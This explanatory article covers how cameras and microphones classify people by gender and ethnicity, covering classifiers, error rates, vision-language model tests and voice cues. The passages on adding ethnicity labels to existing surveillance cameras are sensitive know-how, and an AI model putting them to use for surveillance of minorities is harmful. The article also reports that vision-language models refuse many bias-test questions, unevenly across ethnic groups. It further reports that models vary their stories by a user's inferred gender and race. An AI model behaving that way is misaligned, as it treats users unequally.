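# Recognition of ethnicity and gender by cameras and microphones, and its use to discriminate

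## What does it mean for a camera or microphone to recognise ethnicity or gender?

Demographic classification is the use of software to assign people to groups, such as a gender or an ethnicity, from a photograph, video or sound recording, without identifying them individually. European Union law calls this biometric categorisation. Classifying people by gender, almost always as "male" or "female", is called automatic gender recognition, and classifying them by ethnic or racial group is called ethnicity recognition. Shops use such software to learn what sort of customers they attract, researchers use it to measure the mix of people in large image collections, and police in China have used it to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The labels can do harm if they are wrong, which may happen more often for some groups than for others, or if they are right and somebody uses them to treat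 a group worse.

### One passer-by, three tasks

When a woman walks past a camera on a shopping street, the camera's software may do three things with her picture: check whether it contains a face, work out whose face it is, and work out what kind of face it is. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, distinguishes these three tasks.

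Face detection means marking the part of an image that contains a face. It does not identify or describe the person. The software can miss a face or mark part of the background as one. If it misses a person's face, every later step leaves that person out.

Identification means matching a person's face to a known individual's record. The British Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes how police there do this with live video. Software compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people and immediately deletes the image if there is no match. If there is a possible match, an officer decides whether to approach the person.

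Demographic classification does not require a watchlist. The software labels every passer-by whose face it finds, for example as "female" and perhaps "white" or "Asian", even if no one holds a record of that person. Software can do the same three tasks with sound from a microphone: detect that someone is speaking, match the voice to a known speaker, or label the speaker as, say, a man with a particular accent.

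### Why classification is not identification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software from companies around the world. Its report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how classification differs from face recognition. A classifier's developers fix the possible answers in advance, and the software uses a single image to pick one. Face recognition, which has no built-in list of people, turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two such lists are. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the two pictures as the same person. A group label could not replace this comparison because, as *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out, traits that many people share cannot adequately tell two individuals apart.

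Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report by a researcher at the surveillance-industry publication IPVM, notes that companies often market ethnicity detection as an extension of face recognition, although it requires the separate work of collecting and labelling thousands of faces of the group in question. EFF, the American digital-rights group, describes a single "faceprint", the list of numbers drawn from a face, that can be used both to match people and to guess their sex. These accounts are compatible because a developer can reuse the early steps of a face-matching system but needs a different last step and labelled examples to train it. A police force that owns a face-matching system therefore does not automatically have an ethnicity classifier, though it may already have much of what it needs to build one.

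A classifier errs by giving a person the wrong label, while a matching system either takes two people for one (a false match) or fails to connect two pictures of the same person (a false non-match). When Grother and colleagues ran 189 matching algorithms on photographs from US government files, false match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor below 3. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting or a badly angled camera increases false non-matches, but false match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are good, for instance because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group.

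Press reports have often confused classification with recognition. The *New York Times* headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy" was about a study of gender classification that had not tested face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) criticises the coverage for generally missing this distinction. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, a primer partly funded by the US Department of Homeland Security and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that many claims about the dangers of facial recognition are really about classification. The confusion arises partly because people use "facial recognition" informally for anything a computer does with a face, as Buolamwini and colleagues observe.

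*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) tested whether systems that get a person's gender wrong also tend to get their identity wrong, using three gender classifiers, two face matchers and about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of black and white Americans. Two pictures of different people were less likely to produce a false match if the classifier had mislabelled one of them, perhaps because the two faces looked less alike. But people whose pictures got a mixture of right and wrong gender labels had more false non-matches. A gender classifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to a matching system's error rate.

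### What the labels stand for

Sex is biological. Gender also includes the social side of being a man or a woman, including how people dress and present themselves, and gender identity is a person's inner sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. A photograph shows only outward appearance. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million pictures of people from the web for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They stress that clothing, hair and facial features do not establish either sex or gender identity. Their classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was out of view. It also had no label for non-binary people, which they acknowledge as a failing but see no reliable way to fix from pictures.

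Ethnic categories are harder to define. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) defines race as a social and political construct that divides people by perceived physical differences, and ethnicity as based on shared culture, including language, religion, diet, nationality, and sometimes common ancestry. Nationality in the strict sense is a legal tie to a state, and skin tone is a colour. Classifiers commonly mix these in one list. For example, Girrbach and colleagues used a list, in line with earlier datasets, that has "Black" and "White" (skin colour) next to "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" (geography) and "Hispanic" (ethnicity).

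Of all these, skin tone is the only one that a camera comes close to measuring. Researchers can take it directly with a colormeter held to the skin, as *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) did, recording volunteers' self-reported race separately. Software can also estimate it from the pixels of a photograph. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, use a quantity called the individual typology angle:

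ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin in the picture and b* is its position between blue and yellow. Lower angles mean darker skin. Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 20 has an angle of 45 degrees, and skin with L* = 40 and the same b* has an angle of about −27 degrees. Even this measure is imprecise, because the light on the street changes the pixels, and Lafargue and colleagues found that one angle can fit several classes of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types.

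A microphone can measure the pitch of a voice, but no camera or microphone can measure ethnicity, nationality or gender identity. Software has to infer these, and largely sex as well, from looks and sounds that tend to accompany each category, much as an onlooker would.

It therefore matters who decides the correct label. Labels can be perceived, meaning that an observer or a model assigns them, or self-reported by the person. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that most image collections lack self-reported labels, so researchers guess race and gender from the picture. Lafargue and colleagues, for example, decided each person's gender by a majority vote of three annotators. "Accuracy" then means agreement with observers, so if they take a transgender woman for a man and the software labels her male, the test counts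 that label as correct.

How often perceived and self-reported labels differ depends heavily on the group. In one American health survey that Lu and colleagues cite, observers agreed with 98% of people who called themselves White and 96% of those who called themselves Black, but with only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Observers also disagree with each other. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011), observers estimated the race of 1,919 orthodontic patients from their records. Agreement was high for African and European Americans and lower for Asian, Hispanic and Native Americans. The clue observers most often agreed on was the patient's name, which a street camera does not record. On the web images, agreement between two human annotators on race and ethnicity was 0.654, where 1 is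 perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The classifier's agreement with them averaged 0.638, and it probably could not have done much better given how little the humans agreed.

Self-reports can also change over time. About 6% of respondents gave the US census a different race in 2010 than in 2000. Lu and colleagues still prefer self-reports, except in studies of discrimination, where the perceived label can be more informative because people who discriminate act on what they perceive.

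### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 people pass the camera in a morning and that 50 of them belong to some ethnic group. The software labels 45 of these 50 as members, and also, wrongly, 95 of the other 950. Then:

- The base rate is the share of the people recorded who really belong to the group: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of the group's members whom the system labels as members: 45 of 50, or 90%.
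- The misclassification rate is the share of people in a group who receive the wrong label: for members, 5 of 50, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-members whom the system labels as members: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of people labelled as members who really are members: 45 of 140, or 32%.

It may seem odd that a system which is right about 90% of members and 90% of non-members should be wrong about two thirds of the people it picks out. The reason is the base rate. There are so many more non-members that a tenth of them outnumber nearly all the members. In general,

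precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

and if half the people on the street belonged to the group, the same software would have a precision of 90%.

Human labellers have the same problem. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compared the race that observers entered in US veterans' records with the race that the veterans reported. For "Hispanic White", the observers' sensitivity was 83% and their precision 76%. For the much rarer "Hispanic Black", the figures were 27% and 20%. Of the 3,320 veterans whom observers recorded as Hispanic Black, 657 identified themselves that way. Rarity is only part of the explanation, since the observers also missed most of the group's members.

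A confidence score is the number that a classifier attaches to a label, such as 0.8 for "member". A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean the label has an 80% chance of being right; perhaps only half of the people with that score are members. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.7, a score of 0.8 sets off an alert but a score of 0.6 does not. With a higher threshold, the system wrongly labels fewer non-members but misses more members. If a stricter threshold left 30 members and 19 non-members with the label, precision would rise from 32% to 61%, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 60%.

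### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating a group worse because of the label, while indirect discrimination is a practice that appears neutral but burdens one group more than others.

Discrimination can be indirect. For example, an app for women might ask each new user for a photograph and admit those its software labels female. The app has no rule about skin colour, but if the software mislabels 1 in 100 light-skinned women and 10 in 100 dark-skinned women, the app will refuse dark-skinned women ten times as often. A classifier with an error rate of 1 in 100 for both groups would remove that difference.

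If police stop everyone on the street whom the software labels as a member of the ethnic group, the figures above mean that they stop 45 members and 95 non-members, 140 people in total. If the developer then raises the sensitivity to 98% and lowers the false positive rate to 2%, the police stop 49 members and 19 non-members, 68 people in total. The improvement spares 76 non-members, but the police stop four more members than before, for no reason except their ethnicity. The practice also takes less work, because they now make fewer than one and a half stops for each member they reach, down from about three. A perfect classifier would lead them to stop all 50 members and no one else.

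## How does a camera assign an ethnicity or a gender to a face?

The camera only takes the picture. Software finds the face, turns and crops it to a standard position, converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and uses these numbers to calculate a score for each group on a fixed list. The group with the highest score becomes the label. The label therefore depends on the face, the light, which groups the developer put on the list, and who labelled the faces used to train the software.

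### From the street to a list of numbers

A face has to be large enough in the picture for software to classify it. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021), a collection of labelled photographs for training and testing classifiers, includes only faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels across and shows 12 metres of street, each metre takes up 160 pixels, and a face about 16 centimetres wide takes up about 26, roughly half of that minimum. If the operator zooms in until the picture shows 6 metres, the face takes up about 51. A camera over a shop door is therefore better placed for this work than one that covers a whole square. Video helps a little, because the software can pick the sharpest of many frames.

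A detection network then draws a box around each face or person and gives each box a confidence score. Girrbach and colleagues, who labelled the people in a huge collection of web images, kept every box that scored at least 0.25, a low threshold chosen to miss as few people as possible. An annotator checked 200 of the images and found that 82.5% were boxed correctly, 10% had a box around something that was not human, and 7.5% lacked a box for at least one person. Girrbach and colleagues also discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time.

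Faces that the detector misses are left out of later accuracy tests, which can distort the results. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian collection of faces from political videos, the missed faces were mostly in the lowest-quality images. Its developers therefore expect the true gaps in face-matching accuracy between racial groups to be larger than the ones they measured.

The software then aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, rotates the face upright, scales it and cuts it out. Kärkkäinen and Joo's published code does this with a free library called dlib and leaves a narrow margin around the face. They also offer their pictures with a much wider margin, which includes more of the background.

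The cropped face goes into a neural network, commonly a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which produces the embedding. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, so that its early layers respond to edges and its later ones to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and relates each square to the others. Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, used one that cuts a face into overlapping squares 12 pixels wide, with a new square starting every 8 pixels. Lafargue and colleagues took embeddings of up to 2,048 numbers from a convolutional network. Usually no single number in an embedding stands for anything a person could name, but pictures that the network treats as similar have similar embeddings.

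### From the numbers to a label

The last step is a classification layer, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. It has a separate set of weights for each group, so it produces one score per group. A formula called softmax turns the scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If z₁ to z_K are the scores for K groups, the confidence score for group i is

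p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

If three groups, A, B and C, have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2. Dividing each exponential by the total gives 0.66 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.10 for C, so the software outputs A.

The classifier outputs A even if the person belongs to none of the three groups, because "none" is not an option. Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 also become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A face that matches all three groups badly, but A slightly less badly, can therefore get the same confidence score as a face that matches A quite well.

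Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the groups in the US census but dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. A classifier trained on their list will give a Native American one of seven other labels. The label can also change with the length of the list. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, a study of referees in American women's professional basketball, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) ran the FairFace classifier on portraits of players, coaches and referees. The classifier can use a list of four groups or one of seven. It labelled one referee "White" with a confidence score of 0.94 on the four-group list, which has no Latino group, and "Latino" with a score of 0.62 on the seven-group list.

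A developer can make the choice less forced by adding a label such as "unclear", or the operator can set a threshold score below which a face gets no label. The face in the worked example gets the label A with a threshold of 0.6, but no label with a threshold of 0.7. However, a threshold does not reliably catch people whose category is missing from the list, such as the referee, whose score of 0.94 would pass almost any threshold.

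The weights come from training on faces that already have labels. For each face, the training program calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss,

L = −ln(p_y)

where p_y is the confidence score for the group on the face's label. If the label in the worked example is A, the loss is −ln(0.66), or about 0.42. If the label is C, the loss is about 2.3. The program then changes the weights to reduce the loss. The push on each score equals the target (1 for the labelled group and 0 for the others) minus the current confidence score. With A as the label, this means a push of +0.34 for A, −0.24 for B and −0.10 for C. The program repeats this over many thousands of faces until the average loss stops falling.

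This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct. If annotators consistently mistook one group for another, a network with a low loss would repeat the mistake. Training also does not necessarily produce a general representation of male or female faces. Jaiswal and colleagues compared 266 combinations of network, loss formula and test collection, and concluded from the embeddings that the networks did not represent a "female face" uniformly across collections.

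### Why it is cheap to add, and where the label goes

A face-matching system already finds faces and produces embeddings, so a developer needs to add little to make it predict ethnicity or gender. Jaiswal and colleagues took a network that produced embeddings for face matching, added two small layers, and trained it on about 17,000 photographs to predict gender. A single layer that turns an embedding of 512 numbers into three scores, one per group, has 1,539 adjustable values (512 × 3 weights, plus one constant per group). The networks in their study had between 8 million and 7 billion such values.

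An embedding may contain information about a person's ethnicity or gender even if nobody designed it to. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on embeddings from general-purpose image models were about 99.9% accurate on gender with most of the models. The pictures came from a face-recognition benchmark, so accuracy would probably be lower with a street camera. Still, the result suggests that an organisation that has stored embeddings for another purpose could label the people later without going back to the pictures.

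Many newer cameras contain a chip that can run a small neural network, so they can do all the steps themselves and send out only the labels. An older camera sends its video to a recorder or a server, which can process the pictures from many cameras. The work can also be split, with the camera finding and cropping the faces and the server doing the rest. If the existing pictures are sharp enough, the function can therefore be added without new cameras, through a software update or a licence and perhaps a stronger server. The developer pays the main cost, which is collecting and labelling the training faces, and can spread it over every camera sold.

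The system can then store the label as metadata, a line of text such as "14:03, camera 6, female, 0.93" attached to the recording. An operator can search a day of these lines for women, or only those on one street between two and three o'clock, without watching any video. Some Chinese cameras have included ethnicity as a searchable field. The system can also send an alert when someone's confidence score for a chosen group passes the threshold. Or it can add one to a count and delete the picture, which is enough for a shop that wants to know what share of its customers are women.

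Labelling errors affect counts and alerts differently. If 500 women and 500 men enter a shop and the software mislabels 5% of each, the errors cancel out and it counts 500 women and 500 men, although 50 people have the wrong label. The count is wrong only if the software mislabels more of one group than the other. If it mislabels 10% of the women and 2% of the men, for example, it counts 460 women. Errors don't cancel out in alerts, because each wrong label leads the operator to a particular person.

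### Who labels the training faces

The labels in FairFace came from people who looked at photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their 108,501 faces from a public collection of pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Earlier collections consisted mainly of white faces, often celebrities. To avoid this, they labelled 7,125 random faces, estimated the mix of people in the pictures from each country, and adjusted how many pictures they took from each. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe.

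Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more people judged the face, and if those three did not agree either, Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a classifier on the labels, ran it on the same pictures, and rechecked by hand every face on which the classifier and the workers differed.

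The seven groups are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that Latino is often treated as an ethnicity, but count it as a race that one can judge from a face. Balancing the groups made classifiers more consistent, at least on other pictures that Mechanical Turk workers had labeled, but it could not make the labels match how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

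Of the eight collections that Jaiswal and colleagues used, only the Chicago Face Database, with 1,441 pictures of volunteers, had labels from the people shown. UFPR-PEs takes its race and colour labels from records in which people declared their own group, and its developers stress that this is a social and administrative classification, not a biological one. Collections with self-reported labels are more useful for checking a classifier than for training one. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested the FairFace classifier on the Chicago pictures and found that it was right about gender 97% of the time and, after the seven racial groups were merged into four, about race roughly 90% of the time.

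Labelling by hand is slow, so developers now also use other models to label images. Girrbach and colleagues did this in 2025 for LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. They began with gender, using three multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, to sort 3 million cropped images of people into "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders) and "unclear". They then chose 100,000 of these images, 25,000 for each label. All three models agreed on the chosen images, except for about a quarter of the "mixed" ones, where the researchers accepted agreement between two models because the label was so rare. They trained a smaller classifier on the chosen images and used it to label everyone else.

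For ethnicity, they also searched the captions for countries and other words associated with each of seven groups, and had the three models label a million images per group. They kept only the figures that all three models labeled the same way, and trained a second classifier on 25,000 of these per group plus 25,000 "unclear" ones.

On pictures held back for testing, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the ethnicity classifier 87.4%. Those pictures had passed the same filter as the training pictures, so the figures describe fairly clear cases. On two outside collections the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%, and Girrbach and colleagues suspect that wrong labels in the second collection explain part of the drop. The filter may also narrow the range of faces the classifier learns to associate with each group, because a face gets into the training set only if three models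 all rate it as typical. Requiring the models to agree makes careless errors less likely, but it doesn't remove assumptions they share, and they probably learned from similar web images.

### Measuring skin tone

Some developers avoid ethnic labels and measure skin colour instead. In the method Colombe and colleagues describe, software marks 68 landmarks on the face, including the jawline, eyebrows and lips, draws an outline around them and discards everything outside it. A colour filter then removes pixels that are unlikely to be skin or that the lighting has distorted. A clustering program sorts the remaining pixels into five main colours and averages them, giving more weight to colours that cover more of the face. The result is a lightness value, L*, from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest).

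The result depends on how the method combines the colours. Suppose the five colours have lightness values of 70, 65, 60, 50 and 30 and cover 30%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the skin. The weighted average is 61.5. Lafargue and colleagues mention another method that keeps only the brightest cluster, which here would give 70. Shadows affect the brightest cluster less than the average, but a shiny forehead affects it more.

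Developers need a scale to sort people into classes. The six types of the Fitzpatrick scale describe how skin reacts to the sun and features such as freckles, hair colour and eye colour. A photograph does not show how easily someone burns, so annotators guess from the colour of the skin. Lafargue and colleagues had three annotators, who rarely all agreed on whether a face was type III or type IV, so the researchers merged the two. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google published in 2022, has ten shades and describes only colour. It covers dark skin in more detail, but Lafargue and colleagues chose not to use it because so many shades make it hard to separate people into groups.

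Skin tone is a poor substitute for ethnicity. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured it in their own collection and found that it did not distinguish East Asian from white faces at all. Among the 505 basketball players, those the FairFace classifier labelled black had lightness values from about 21 to 71, and the others from about 42 to 79, so a player with a value of 60 could be in either group. Skin tone is more useful for checking whether a gender classifier makes more errors on darker faces, because that check doesn't require knowing anyone's ethnicity.

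### When the face is hidden

Cameras often film people from behind, from far away or in masks. Software can then classify the whole person by the same steps, but it draws the box around the body and is trained on full-body pictures. It can use hair, build and clothing, and in video, the way a person walks.

The gender classifier for LAION-400M labels boxes that contain whole people, so it can use clothes as well as faces. Two annotators checked 648 of its pictures, and the classifier never chose "male" where they chose "female", or the reverse. The disagreements were over pictures the annotators called "unclear" or "mixed" but the classifier still gave a gender, sometimes based on the clothes. A label based on clothes is a guess from how people usually dress, so it will probably be wrong more often for a woman in work overalls, and in places where people dress differently from those in the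 training pictures.

A mask may leave only the area around the eyes visible. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, on this area without any extra training. CLIP labelled gender well from full faces, but was strongly biased towards "male" when it saw only the eye area. The cause was a misplaced dividing line between the two labels, so a developer might correct the bias by moving the line, without a new network.

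### General models that classify without training for it

CLIP is a vision-language model, a type of model that learns from pictures paired with text. Such a model can label people by gender or ethnicity although nobody trained it as a classifier for either. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length. To classify a face, the user writes one phrase per group, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the program finds the phrase whose embedding is most similar to that of the picture, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP multiplies each similarity by about 100 and applies softmax to get confidence scores, so a tiny difference in similarity can produce a label that looks quite certain. For example, similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 become 25 and 23, which softmax converts to confidence scores of 0.88 and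 0.12.

The user can add an ethnic group by typing another phrase, without collecting and labelling thousands of faces, which was until recently the main obstacle to building an ethnicity classifier. The model must still choose one of the groups it is offered. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared CLIP with the FairFace classifier on 1,832 AI-generated faces whose intended race and gender the researchers knew. With four racial groups, CLIP was right about race 95.3% of the time and FairFace 95.7%, and both were right about gender more than 99% of the time. FairFace sometimes chose a group outside the four, which the researchers counted as no answer, while CLIP always chose one of the four. Image generators tend to produce typical faces, so accuracy would probably be lower on photographs.

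Chatbots that accept pictures are even simpler to use, because the user can just ask. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, took about 2,000 FairFace photographs, balanced by race and gender, and cropped each one both tightly around the face and loosely, with some background. They asked nine models to answer "male" or "female" and to pick a race from seven lettered options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 50% on gender and 14% on race.

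| Model | Gender, tight crop | Gender, loose crop | Race, tight crop | Race, loose crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 56.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.1 | 96.9 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Dream-VL | 94.1 | 97.2 | 63.7 | 68.1 |
| MMaDA | 80.2 | 93.9 | 23.1 | 23.8 |

The first three models write their answers word by word. Dream-VL and MMaDA are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes. "Correct" means that the model agreed with the Mechanical Turk workers. Including the background usually helped, which suggests that the models label partly from things other than the face. MMaDA was wrong about race three times out of four, but every answer was one of the seven options, so an operator who checked only the form of the answers would not notice the errors.

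In other recent tests, models also scored above 90% on gender. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) measured 95.4% for Microsoft's Phi, 95.9% for Alibaba's Qwen, 96.7% for Google's Gemini and 98.8% for Google's Gemma. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave models invented social-media posts and asked them to infer facts about the author. The average score for sex was 18.5 out of 100 from text alone and 92.9 with the pictures. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), which used people's everyday videos, the best model inferred gender correctly in 91.7% of cases and did better than human judges. The models in this test could answer "unknown", and some did so very often on harder questions. GPT-4o mini, for instance, named an occupation in only 3.5% of cases. Models with an "unknown" option achieve high accuracy partly by leaving out the hard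 cases, which a camera system with a fixed list cannot do.

Commercial models also refuse some questions about people in pictures. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions, such as whether the person shown is a CEO or a secretary, from each of four bias tests. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81% to 100%. Three models that anyone can download refused 35% to 94%. These questions concern jobs and character, and a model that refuses them may still answer "male or female?". Gemini scored 96.7% on gender, so it can't have refused many of those questions. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet now have successors, which may behave differently.

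Models can also refuse questions about some ethnic groups more often than others. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models the same questions about pictures of white, black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, and found refusal rates from 0 to 65%. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about Asian people. The test used only ten pictures per group, all made by an image generator, but the differences between groups persisted when they repeated it with real photographs.

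A model that refuses to state a person's ethnicity or gender may still use it. Hirota and colleagues asked models for stories about an imaginary person and attached an unrelated photograph, with a note that it showed the user. None of the 20 models they tested refused, and all of them gave different results for different groups of users. Stories were more often about mechanics when the user was a man, and about nurses when the user was a woman. GPT-5 was among the least affected, but its stories also varied with the gender and race of the person in the photograph.

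## What can a microphone tell about a speaker's gender or ethnicity?

Software can usually tell from a few seconds of clear speech whether an adult's voice sounds male or female. It relies mainly on pitch and resonance, which depend on the size of the speaker's vocal folds and vocal tract. Ethnicity has no comparable effect on the voice. Software that labels a speaker's ethnicity or origin has to guess from accent or dialect, which people learn from those around them.

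### Pitch and resonance

The pitch of a voice depends on how many times per second the vocal folds in the larynx open and close as air passes between them. Men's vocal folds are on average longer and thicker than women's, so they vibrate more slowly, typically about 120 times a second (120 hertz, or Hz) compared with about 200 for women. The ranges overlap, so a voice at 160 Hz could belong to a man or a woman.

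The sound then travels through the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. Like an organ pipe, the tract strengthens some frequencies more than others, and phoneticians call these resonances formants. The simplest model treats the tract as an even tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. A quarter of a sound wave fits into such a tube at its lowest resonance, so the wave is four times as long as the tube and its frequency is

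F1 = c / 4L

Here c is the speed of sound in the warm air of the tract, about 350 metres per second, and L is the length of the tract. A tract of 17.5 cm, typical of a man, gives 350 / (4 × 0.175) = 500 Hz. One of 14.5 cm, typical of a woman, gives about 600 Hz. The next two resonances are three and five times as high, which is 1,500 and 2,500 Hz for the longer tract and about 1,800 and 3,000 Hz for the shorter one. All three resonances are about a fifth higher in the shorter tract.

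A real vocal tract isn't an even tube, because the tongue and lips change its shape with every vowel. This moves the first resonance much further than the difference between the sexes does, so software has to compare similar vowels or average over several seconds of speech. It also helps to measure both pitch and resonance. For instance, a man can easily raise his pitch but can do little to shorten his vocal tract.

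Both cues are only rough measures of the body. Before puberty, boys' voices are hard to tell from girls'. Testosterone treatment lowers a transgender man's pitch, but oestrogen does not raise a transgender woman's pitch once her voice has broken. Software may therefore label her male unless she has trained her voice.

### From a recording to a label

Developers can measure pitch and formants directly, but most now use a neural network. The software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies, and feeds the measurements to the network. The network turns a recording of any length into an embedding of fixed length. Developers usually train it to tell speakers apart, so that two recordings of one person get similar embeddings. Since pitch and resonance help to tell people apart, the embedding also contains information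 about gender, which a small classifier can extract, much as it can from the embedding of a face.

Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, did this with VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube. They used an existing speaker-recognition network that produces 192 numbers per recording, and trained a small classifier for each of four attributes on about 1.1 million recordings of 5,994 people. They tested the classifiers on 118 other people. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when a classifier used one recording and when it averaged its results over all of a person's recordings (around 300 on average). The "weighted guess" is a random guess weighted by how common each label is.

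| Attribute | Possible labels | Weighted guess | One recording | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 55 | 99 | 99 |
| Age group | 3 | 71 | 76 | 83 |
| Accent | 29 | 39 | 64 | 75 |
| Profession | 6 | 42 | 53 | 60 |

Gender recognition from a single recording was 99% accurate. With 118 people, that is about one mistake, so the test can't show much about which speakers are hard to label. The speakers were celebrities being interviewed, who tend to speak clearly into a good microphone, and accuracy would probably be lower on a noisy street.

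Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such labels could identify a speaker. Among 72 people for whom they knew all four attributes, 39% had a combination that nobody else shared, and 32% still did when they used the classifiers' labels instead of the true ones. A combination is less likely to be unique in a larger group. The four attributes allow 1,044 combinations, so in a town of 100,000 about a hundred people would share each one on average. The labels would narrow down a search for a speaker there but wouldn't be enough to identify them.

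Altering a voice to hide the speaker's identity doesn't necessarily hide their gender. Rahman and colleagues tried four methods of doing this, and after one of them the classifier still got gender right 80% of the time. After the other three, its accuracy fell to between 47% and 67%. They had trained the classifier only on unaltered speech, so one trained on altered speech would probably do better.

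### Why ethnicity is a different problem

Children pick up the accent of the people they grow up with. A daughter of Korean immigrants who grows up in Glasgow will probably sound Glaswegian, and a microphone cannot detect where her parents came from. Accent and dialect (which also includes differences in words and grammar) can indicate ethnicity only where people of one ethnic group mostly grow up together, and even there some members will speak differently and some outsiders will speak the same way.

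The accent result in the table is therefore weaker evidence about ethnicity than it may seem. Rahman and colleagues had no recordings with expert accent labels, so they used each celebrity's nationality, taken from Wikipedia. "Correct" means that the classifier named the right nationality, which may not match the speaker's accent or ethnicity. Australians, for example, have many ethnic backgrounds. If the 29 nationalities were equally common, a weighted guess would be right only about 3% of the time. The baseline is 39%, so a few nationalities make up most of the test. The classifier did clearly better than guessing, but it might do worse on a more even mix of speakers.

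People make the same inference and act on it. The classic demonstration is *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, by the linguists Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999). Baugh, who is Black and grew up with several dialects, telephoned landlords around San Francisco about apartments they had advertised. He used the same words each time, but spoke in African American English, Chicano English (a dialect of many Mexican Americans) or standard American English. In Woodside, a wealthy and mostly white town, he got an appointment about 70% of the time in standard English, 29% in African American English and 22% in Chicano English. In East Palo Alto, where most residents were Black or Hispanic, his success rate was highest in African American English, at about 79%, compared with 58% in standard English.

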